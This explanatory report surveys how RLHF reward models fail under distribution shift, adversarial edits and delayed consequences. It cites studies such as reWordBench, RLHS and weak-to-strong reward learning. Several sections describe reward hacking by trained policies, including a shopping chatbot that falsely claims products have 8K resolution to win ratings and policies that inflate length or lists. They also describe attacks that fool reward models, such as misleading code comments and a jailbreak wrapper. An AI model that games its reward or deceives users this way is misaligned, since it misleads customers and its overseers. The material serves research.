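# How reward models hold up under distribution shift, adversarial inputs and delayed consequences

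## What is a reward model, and what would make it robust?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would judge the response to be. Most reward models are language models that output a number instead of predicting the next word. They are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method developers use to turn models that only continue text into assistants that follow instructions. People can compare tens of thousands of responses by hand, but training an assistant requires scores for many more, which the reward model supplies.

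The score is a proxy that developers optimise or rely on in place of the quality they want, which researchers often call the true reward. A reward model can match human judgement closely on responses like those in its training data but stop matching it when the responses change, when someone looks for weaknesses in the model, or when the effects of a response appear only later.

### From comparisons to a score

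Developers usually train reward models on comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. Each answer gives a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one. The researchers released 64,832 such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sped up collection by asking labelers to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs.

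These labels carry limited information. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes interfaces that let labelers mark one response as slightly or much better than another, but he notes that developers still reduce the answer to a binary label before training. He also points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Labelers' biases, such as a preference for longer or flattering answers, also pass into the data.

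In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shopping assistant. The chatbot can see a table with the price and features of three products, but the customer has to ask for this information. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, a very fine picture standard. One reply lists the resolution and price of each set, another recommends a set without giving reasons, and a labeler picks the first.

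To turn such verdicts into a score, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that they had already trained to summarise, added a layer that outputs one number, and fitted the whole to the comparisons. The link between numbers and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

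P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the detailed reply scores 1.2 and the bare recommendation 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted preference for the detailed reply is about 69%. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The labeler preferred the detailed reply, so the loss under this formula is 0.37. Had the labeler preferred the other reply, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

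The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the labeler's verdict just as well, and adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change any predicted preference. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a 1.2 on a question about televisions is better or worse than a 0.9 on a question about laptops. Developers commonly shift the scores so that some reference set averages zero (the InstructGPT team used responses written by its labelers), but this shifts the scores for all prompts by the same amount, so it doesn't make them comparable across prompts. One could instead ask people to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons improved reward models significantly, especially where responses to the same prompt were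 similar.

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the formula also assumes that people's preferences depend only on a difference in reward and that they are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Both assumptions fail in practice, according to the same paper. A single number per response cannot represent a circular preference, however much data one collects.

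### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward for a policy, which is the model that writes the responses. The policy generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise the score alone. They maximised

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

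where π(y | x) is the probability of the reply under the policy in training, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the policy at the start, and β sets the weight of the second term. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. It is zero when the two policies are identical. At one nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the policy's replies are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps replies from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training.

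In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n replies to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one, without training the policy. Developers also use scores to filter data, for example by discarding every reply below some threshold, or to grade a finished system's answers.

These uses depend on different properties of the score. Best-of-n sampling needs only the right order among replies to one prompt. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps, because the optimiser trades them off against the KL penalty, so doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Using one fixed threshold for many prompts requires scores that are comparable between prompts, which the comparisons leave undetermined.

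### Wrong rankings, wrong sizes and wrong confidence

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is below 100% because the people who label the test pairs disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each label is an independent draw from the views of such labelers, even a perfect reward model would match a single labeler on at most about 84% of pairs.

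Calibration, a separate property, means that a reward model's predicted probabilities match what happens. Among all the pairs where a calibrated model gives one response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins about 70% of the time. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measures calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). Test pairs are sorted into ten bins by the model's confidence in its pick. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of pairs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs fall in a bin with 65% average confidence and 62% accuracy, and the other 400 in a bin with 92% average confidence and 77% accuracy. The ECE is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 15, or 7.8 percentage points. The paper tested a public reward model on English summaries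 of the kind it was trained on, and found an accuracy of 72.3% and an ECE of 14.53%.

A reward model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but raises the 69% prediction for the two television replies to 83%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that in image and text classifiers of the time, calibration had worsened even as classification error fell, and that a very simple rescaling of the outputs often fixed this. Rescaling seems to work for reward models too. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a two-parameter rescaling on half of a test set and got an ECE below 3% on the other half. Both halves came from the same source, so it's unclear whether the same rescaling would work on data from a different source. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that the well-calibrated reward models on a public leaderboard also tended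 to be accurate, but with enough exceptions that both properties have to be measured.

The gap between two scores can also be the wrong size even when the ranking and the confidence are right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap reflects how consistently people prefer one response, not how strongly they prefer it. Nearly every labeler would choose a reply without a spelling mistake over the same reply with one, so the gap should be large even though the mistake hardly matters. Labelers who can't check a television's resolution might split evenly between an honest reply and a false one, so the gap should be close to zero even though a customer's money depends on the difference. A perfectly calibrated reward model would reproduce both gaps, and training a policy on it would prioritize correct spelling over getting the resolution right.

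### Four ways in which use departs from training

A reward model's accuracy and calibration depend on the set of inputs it is given. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested process reward models, which estimate from a partial solution how likely a model is to reach the right answer. The estimates were too high, especially when a weaker model wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Four kinds of change matter here, and the shopping assistant can encounter all of them.

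A reward model may face prompts or responses unlike those it was trained on, even when nobody is trying to exploit it. For example, a team might train one on English conversations about televisions, then use it for laptops, for customers who write in French, or for replies from another chatbot with a different style. LeVine and colleagues tested changes in prompts and changes in responses separately, because a reward model may handle one but not the other. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also counts the annotation protocol as part of the distribution, since two datasets about helpfulness may come from labelers with different instructions. The paper stresses that the usual held-out test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, shows only whether the model has learned that source's preferences. The model can score well on that test and still lose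 much of its accuracy on another dataset about the same quality, such as helpfulness.

**Responses moved by optimisation.** Here the customers and their questions stay the same, but the replies change because training pushes them towards higher scores. If labelers slightly favoured warm and detailed replies, the trained assistant may become effusive and very long, well beyond anything the labelers compared. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation moves the policy into regions where the reward model had little training data and superficial signs of quality dominate the score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a run in which the policy kept exploiting one pattern for inflated rewards until training collapsed. The KL penalty is meant to limit this movement. Experiments are needed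 to measure how far the policy can move under a given reward model before true quality falls, a problem called overoptimisation.

A reward model may face inputs chosen to mislead it. For example, a seller who knows that the model picks among an assistant's replies could try out product descriptions until one reliably raises the score of replies that quote it. That description may look unlike anything a customer or chatbot would normally write and may be very rare in ordinary traffic, so a test on typical conversations would probably miss it. A KL penalty would also offer little protection, because it constrains only the policy, and the seller writes the description. Robustness to such inputs depends on how the model handles the worst one the seller can find with the effort available, and average accuracy is a poor measure of that.

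**Consequences that arrive after the judgement.** In an example from Liang and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation told a customer who asked for 8K resolution that two of the three products had it, when none did. Such a customer leaves the conversation pleased and discovers the error at home, after giving the rating. Liang and colleagues scored the true outcome separately: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, and a positive value, higher for cheaper purchases, for buying one that has it. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. Language models played the customers, so the results are little evidence of how often real shoppers would be fooled. But even a reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would have steered the chatbot the same way, because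 the ratings themselves were wrong about the outcome. It therefore matters whether raters judge a response before or after seeing its consequences.

In practice these changes occur together. The false 8K claim arose because optimisation favoured whatever pleased customers when they gave their ratings, and a reward model trained on data about televisions could make the same mistake with laptops.

### Robust under which conditions?

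Calling a reward model robust means little without saying what it is robust to. A usable claim specifies a set of conditions, a kind of error and a tolerance, and it holds if the error stays below the tolerance under every condition in the set. For changed prompts and responses, the set might be a list of product categories and languages. For optimisation, it might be every policy within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy, and for a hostile seller, every product description under 200 words. For delayed consequences, the conditions must include when the outcome is measured, such as at checkout or a month after delivery. The kind of error should fit the use. A team that only does best-of-n sampling needs the reward model to rank responses correctly, but can ignore errors in the size of the gaps between their scores.

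*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) builds such a set into training. It trains the reward model to do well on the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the training data. The distance is total variation, so at ρ = 0.2 the probability of any kind of input may rise or fall by at most 20 percentage points. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the robust version improved on ordinary Bradley–Terry training as ρ grew to 0.2, with a gain of 23.4 points on one group of reasoning tasks. Performance dropped beyond 0.2, which the paper attributes to the very large class of shifts that training had to cover. The best value came from one benchmark and could well be different on another. But the drop is consistent with a trade-off in which protecting against more conditions reduces accuracy on the ones that occur. If that trade-off holds, a developer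 who wants a robust reward model has to decide which conditions to protect against.

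## How much accuracy is lost when prompts, responses or annotators change?

The loss ranges from nothing to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the change and the reward model. Translating the prompts lowered one model's accuracy by two percentage points, while misleading comments in computer code lowered another's from 96% to 10%. Both changes affect only the text, so the same response should still be better. But if new annotators want something different, the old label may be wrong for them.

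### Translated prompts and responses

In an early measurement from 2023, LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model on English summaries, then tested it again after machine-translating the original posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They averaged the results over the three languages.

| Post (prompt) | Summary (response) | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
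| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

In English, the model's accuracy was 22.3 points above chance. Translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6 points, while translating the posts lowered it by only 2.0. Even when the researchers made the prompts completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. This stability may not be a good sign, because a model that mostly rates how well a summary reads will lose little accuracy when the post changes but will also miss a summary that misreports the post.

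To vary the size of the shift, the team randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words with increasing probability. As the summaries degraded, accuracy fell at first while the model's confidence stayed high, so it was overconfident on text just outside its training data. Under heavy damage, confidence fell too, and the model became better calibrated than on ordinary summaries. Its results on translated text resembled those on text with about 15% of the words changed, where it was overconfident.

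The good calibration far from the training data doesn't necessarily mean the model is useful there. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose between responses. LeVine and colleagues also note that once most words are random, it's unclear whether the original labeler's choice still applies.

Could a developer detect such inputs and set them aside? The same team tried the energy score, a method borrowed from classifiers. For a pair of responses it is

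energy = −log(e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)),

so two low scores give a high energy, which marks the pair as unfamiliar. One way to grade a detector is to draw one shifted pair and one ordinary pair at random and count how often the shifted pair looks more unfamiliar. Guessing gives 50%. The energy score managed 63% when only the posts were in another language, 73% when only the summaries were, and 77% when both were. On the usual definition of the paper's other measure, a threshold that lets through 95% of ordinary pairs would also let through 60% of the fully translated ones.

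Problems are also to be expected in principle, because the energy depends on the level of the scores, which training on comparisons does not determine. Two poor English summaries could look unfamiliar only because they are poor. The study used one small model and one summarisation dataset, so it is weak evidence about how much accuracy larger, newer reward models lose.

### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

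*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models of late 2024 on altered versions of RewardBench. Seven of the models output a score, and three are generative models that read two responses and pick one. The researchers applied 28 changes. Some preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or putting spaces around punctuation. Others preserve only the ranking. For example, adding stray quotation marks to both responses makes both a little worse, but the better one should still rank higher.

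Some of the changes imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, speech transcription and letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones. Others are more artificial. One puts the better response in quotation marks before the prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore it. Another encodes the prompt in Rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers also wrote changes for particular subjects, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of incorrect code, which doesn't affect what the code does.

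The table shows accuracy in percent before and after seven of the changes for four of the models. The first three have 8 billion parameters and output scores, and the last is a generative model with 70 billion.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | URM-LLaMa-3.1 | GRM-Llama3 | Self-taught-evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91 → 87 | 85 → 84 | 90 → 82 | 91 → 85 |
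| Look-alike letters | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 90 → 51 | 91 → 59 |
| Better response quoted before the prompt | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 92 → 58 | 92 → 87 |
| Prompt in Rot-13 | 91 → 66 | 87 → 65 | 92 → 28 | 92 → 78 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 91 → 86 | 84 → 79 |
| Misleading comments in code | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 96 → 32 | 98 → 63 |
| A jailbreak text around a harmful request | 91 → 90 | 87 → 75 | 89 → 58 | 91 → 8 |

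Each model has its own weak points, and larger models are not much more robust. The jailbreak text, a role-play script meant to make a chatbot drop its rules, hardly affected the Skywork model but made the much larger Self-taught-evaluator choose the harmful answer over the refusal in 92% of pairs. The score-producing model that was most accurate on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. A few changes improved accuracy. One model rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers appended strings such as "and true is true" to everything.

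A reward model that can no longer interpret the text should score close to chance (50%), which is roughly what happened with the look-alike letters. To score well below chance, it has to respond to something that favours the worse answer. The misleading comments pushed eight of the ten models that low. When the researchers put "# bad" on both programs instead, most models kept nearly all their accuracy, so the drop came from the difference between the comments. The GRM model's 28% accuracy under Rot-13 is harder to explain, since the encoding changed only the prompts.

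The mathematics result also casts doubt on the original scores. In RewardBench, every correct mathematical answer is in a typeset box and every wrong one follows the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered the Skywork model's score by 22 points, so some of its original 95% probably came from recognising the format, which has no bearing on whether an answer is right.

A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues don't guarantee that every one keeps its meaning, so some of the Skywork model's fall from 91% to 75% on paraphrased text may come from changes in meaning. This is a much less likely explanation for the losses from look-alike letters and swapped formats. However, the researchers designed all the changes by hand, without tuning them to any model, and they expect targeted searches to do more harm.

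### What training on paraphrases recovered

The same team then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. Their data came with numerical ratings, so they minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of response y, and α, which they set to 10, controls how strongly the model must agree with itself. They compared it with a standard model on the four parts of RewardBench, averaging over the changes that applied to each.

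| Part of RewardBench | Standard model, original → altered | Paraphrase-trained model, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On the Chat part, the drop in accuracy between original and altered inputs shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. Only 4.3 points of that change came from higher accuracy on altered inputs, and the other 3.1 came from lower accuracy on the originals. On Safety, the model got worse on both, so the smaller drop is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked safety examples. They also argue that accuracy on the original test may partly reflect overfitting to it, in which case losing some of that accuracy would matter less. That seems plausible for the mathematics formats, but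 not for Safety, where accuracy on altered inputs fell too.

Training only on paraphrases also reduced the model's average drop on Chat under all the other kinds of change, from 15.9 points to 8.3. In best-of-n sampling with 64 responses per prompt, a language-model judge favoured the paraphrase-trained model's choices over the standard model's. The paraphrase-trained model's highest win rate across all the tests was 59%.

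### Explicit and implicit reward models

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs directly, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The trained policy then contains an implicit reward model, whose score for a response is

β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

or how much more probable the response has become since the start of training. Developers can use this score to label new pairs, so its accuracy on unfamiliar text matters too.

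Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on one preference dataset and tested it on that dataset's held-out pairs and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets, where the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

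The team also changed prompts and responses separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same labelers had judged both sets, so little besides the input changed. To change the responses, they kept the prompts, generated new replies with other models, and used GPT-4 to label them. The explicit model did better in both tests. Lin and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, suggest this may be because producing a good response is harder than telling a good one from a bad one, and the implicit score depends on a model trained to produce responses.

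The difference carried over into training. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model for two further rounds of DPO on new prompts, using either an explicit or an implicit reward model to label its responses. Against GPT-4's answers, the trained model won 13.9% of comparisons with explicit labels and 11.1% with implicit ones. They tested only one small model, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere.

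### Moving to another preference dataset

Le and colleagues tested how well reward models trained on one dataset perform on others when a weaker model supplies the training labels. This setup, called weak-to-strong generalisation, stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned from half of a dataset with its original labels. It then labelled the other half, and a student with 8 billion parameters learned from those labels. The researchers used three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. They tested both models on held-out pairs from the source dataset and, without further training, on the other two datasets in its group.

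Write A_w(S, T) for the teacher's accuracy on dataset T after training on S, and A_m(S, T) for the student's. The paper has three measures of success:

- raw gain = A_m(S, S) − A_w(S, S)
- out-of-distribution gain = A_m(S, T) − A_w(S, T)
- net transfer score = out-of-distribution gain − max(0, A_w(S, S) − A_m(S, S))

The net transfer score is the student's lead over its teacher on a new dataset, minus any amount by which it trails the teacher on the source dataset. The subtraction matters for SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes out reasons and the weak model makes the final choice. One student trained this way on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, beat its teacher by 9.95 points on another, Anthropic Helpful, but trailed it by 15.67 points on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72.

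Some gains did not transfer. One student trained on Anthropic Harmless, with an extra term that rewards confident predictions, beat its teacher by 3.26 points on that dataset but trailed it by 0.31 on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A student trained only on the weak labels gained 3.09 points on Anthropic Harmless and nothing on RAIL. Still, by the paper's accuracy figures, students trained only on weak labels beat their teachers on the new dataset in 22 of 24 cases, though sometimes by less than a point.

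Beating a small teacher is a weak test, however. A stronger one is to compare the student with a model of the same size trained on the new dataset's own labels, which also accounts for some datasets being harder than others. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a fall of 18.3 points. The same model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored only 72.6% on it. So about 6.7 points of the fall reflect a harder test, and the other 11.6 or so come from training on the wrong dataset.

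That loss averaged 5.2 points over all 24 moves, even with the original labels. The average was 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness ones. The largest loss was 13.9 points, in the move from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3. At the other extreme, models trained on RAIL did about 7 points better on PKU-SafeRLHF, the third harmlessness dataset, than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

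### Anchoring the student to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels from one source shifts the student model's internal representations towards that source's peculiarities and away from general knowledge acquired in pre-training. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a training penalty proportional to the squared distance between the student's and the copy's final-layer activations on each response. Training takes about 14% longer with ANCHOR, and the copy is not needed afterwards.

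When HelpSteer3 was the source dataset, the anchored Llama student scored 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 54.4% for the plain student. The anchored student also improved on HelpSteer3. Across the three measures, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Simpler restraints on training, such as stopping early or penalising changes in the model's weights, recovered part of the benefit. One version of the weight penalty did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset, but much worse on Anthropic Helpful.

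ANCHOR also failed in some settings. With HelpSteer3 as the source and a Qwen model as the student, it scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the plain student and the small teacher, which both scored 59.4%. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to didn't fix this. Training the same Qwen model on HelpSteer3's original labels gave only 58.4%, also below the teacher. The problem seems to be a mismatch between the two datasets, which better training on HelpSteer3 cannot remove.

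The averages show the same pattern. Compared with models trained on the target dataset, the plain student fell short by 6.4 points and the anchored one by 5.5. ANCHOR cut the loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. The remaining 5.2 points were lost in moving between datasets, even with correct labels. It would be useful to know whether anchoring a model trained on the original, correct labels would reduce this larger loss.

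### When annotators want something different

Some of those 5.2 points may not reflect a failure of the reward model to generalise. The preferred response in Anthropic Helpful averages 56 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 389 in HelpSteer3. The labels were also produced differently. People made simple comparisons for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their test changes all of this at once and cannot separate the causes.

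A little arithmetic shows why accuracy alone cannot separate them either. Suppose a reward model agrees with its original annotators on a share a of some new pairs, and a second group of annotators disagrees with the first on a share d. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to those disagreements, it will agree with the second group on

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

of the pairs. With a = 90% and d = 20%, the result is 74%. A model that agrees with its original annotators on only 74% of the new pairs would get the same result if the two groups never disagreed. The first model mostly needs labels from the new group, while the second has trouble with the new text. To find out which situation they are in, developers could have both groups label the same pairs, or hold the labelers fixed while changing the text, as Lin and colleagues did with their news articles.

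If two groups disagree and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them, no reward model can satisfy both. For example, half of an assistant's users may want a two-line answer while the other half want a full explanation, but a model that gives each response a single score has to rank one above the other.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, avoid this ambiguity by making the preference part of the prompt. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 requests, varying their formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then generated four new prompts for each request, each describing a situation that makes a different response the right one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents and another for a talk to teenagers at a safety workshop. Every pair again has a correct label, which a reward model can find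 only by considering what the user wants.

Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that always ranked the four in the same order would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. One of the 24 models tested, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.0% and 25.2%, as if the stated preference made no difference. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, 70.0%, and picked the best response 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger generative model, scored almost the same, with 69.8% and 49.3%. The gap between explicit and implicit reward models also reappeared. Of two Tulu 3 models with the same underlying language model, the explicit one scored 62.7% and the implicit one 55.4%.

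Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether the four responses stayed in the same order. The Skywork model kept the same order across all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, which had to write out a full ranking, did so in only 16%, despite nearly identical accuracy. Some of this instability could arise because the prompt determines only which response should be first, so the other three can be hard to order. The preferences are also synthetic. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the instances. All the text is in English. Reward models could therefore rank responses differently on requests from real users.

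## Why do reward models with equal test scores differ on new inputs?

The choices people make in preference pairs usually fit more than one explanation. Reward models that learn different explanations can get the same score on test pairs from the same source as the training data, but disagree on inputs where those explanations favor different responses. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data do not determine how the model should score responses unlike those it has seen.

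### Length or correctness?

Suppose that in some dataset every preferred answer is correct and long, and every rejected answer is wrong and short. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let l be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let a simple reward model score each answer by

r = a·c + b·l.

The gap between the two scores is a + b in every training pair. Since the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this gap, all models with a + b = 2 have the same loss, 0.13. They also perform the same on held-out pairs from the same source. They differ only when a short, correct answer is paired with a long, wrong one, because the gap is then a − b.

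| Weight on correctness (a) | Weight on length (b) | Predicted preference for the correct answer, training pairs | Same, short correct against long wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Which of these models training produces depends on how prominent each feature is in the model's internal representation of the text. Suppose length is twice as prominent, so that l is 2 for a long answer. Starting from zero, every training step raises b by twice as much as a. When the gap reaches 2, length contributes 1.6 of it and correctness only 0.4. On the new pair, the correct answer trails by 1.2, and the model gives it a 23% chance of being preferred. This happens even though no labeler chose length over correctness, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not change the ratio of b to a.

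Real datasets contain some pairs that separate length from correctness, but a few such pairs may have little effect on a test score. If the longer answer were correct in 98% of pairs and the shorter one in the other 2%, a model that scored answers by length alone would be 98% accurate.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much such models can differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each, again varying only the seed. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two of these models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more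 than half the time.

Some of that disagreement is unsurprising, since several of the 16 summaries may be about equally good. But reward models from the same pretraining run gave each other's top-ranked summaries higher scores than models from other runs did, so the scores depended partly on chance differences between pretraining runs. Agreement fell further when the researchers trained a policy against one of the reward models and used the others to score the policy's summaries.

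### Lists, apologies and long summaries

Training a policy can show which features a reward model scores highly, because the policy produces more of them. In the preference data for Reddit summaries, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries were about twice as long and that the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post had also doubled. When they trained another policy to be factually accurate, the summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves fewer chances for error.

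Some of these preferences aren't visible in the training data. In a dataset of helpful conversations, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained a list, so lists didn't seem to help a reply win. After training, about half of the policy's replies contained one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives another example, a reward model that learned to give high scores to replies containing an apology.

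Wang and colleagues argue that a single score tends to preserve features that are easy to measure, such as length, formatting and deference, and to lose more complicated aspects of quality. A policy can add a list more easily than improve its reasoning, so training favours the list. This explanation fits the examples but doesn't predict which surface feature a given reward model will favour.

Reward models also have more trouble with an unfamiliar writer than with an unfamiliar question. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on responses from 17 language models, using labels from a larger "gold" reward model. On new prompts answered by the same 17, one standard reward model ordered about 85% of pairs as the gold model did. When four other language models wrote the responses, this fell to about 79%. (The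 paper reports a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.705 and 0.587; without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.)

### Learning the cause from stated reasons

Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for some toys. If every training comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can fit the labels perfectly by rewarding red. It will then score a small red box higher than a large blue one.

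The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks, pushing an object to a target and pushing it around a wall to a target. In the first task, the preferred attempts had a blue background and the rejected ones had a grey background. The second task reversed these colours. The researchers then swapped the colours in both tasks and measured how often each reward model still scored the better attempt higher.

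| Reward model | Push | Push around a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on one task | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Standard, trained on both tasks | 36.7% | 22.7% |
| With reasons, strict version | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| With reasons, looser version | 79.3% | 90.0% |

Both standard models did far worse than guessing, so they were mostly relying on the background. The other two learned from comparisons that included a short reason, such as a sentence about keeping a firm grasp.

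Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to divide the score into two parts. A trainable encoder turns each attempt τ into a vector φ(τ), and a frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The score is the inner product of φ(τ) and θ. The method splits φ(τ) into a component along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

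The score then splits in the same way, into r∥ + r⊥. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to r∥ alone, so the part of the score that matches the reason has to explain the preference. The strict version also penalises

(r⊥(τ_A) − r⊥(τ_B))²,

which pushes everything unrelated to the reason towards a tie. The looser version requires only that the two attempts differ more in r∥ than in r⊥, which suits comparisons where several things differ at once. A further term limits the share of the score that r∥ can take up. In the example of long and correct answers, a labeler who wrote "because it is correct" would be telling the model to put the gap into a and keep b close to zero.

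A reason alone probably can't stop the model from relying on background colour. With only one task, the encoder could learn to represent a blue background along the direction of the reason, and the loss would be just as low. This shortcut is harder to learn when similar reasons appear in a second task with the opposite colours. The standard model trained on both tasks had the same two colour schemes in its training data, but it could learn a separate colour rule for each task description.

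In further tests with cubes, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. Removing the term that constrains r⊥ lowered average accuracy after a colour swap from 87.2% to 72.6%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 98%. Developers may not need a reason for every comparison. With reasons on a quarter of the pairs, the strict version scored 78.3% on picking up the larger cube after a swap, compared with 82.0% with reasons on all of them and 54.0% for a standard model. Doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised the strict version's score to 91.3%, but barely helped the models trained without this decomposition.

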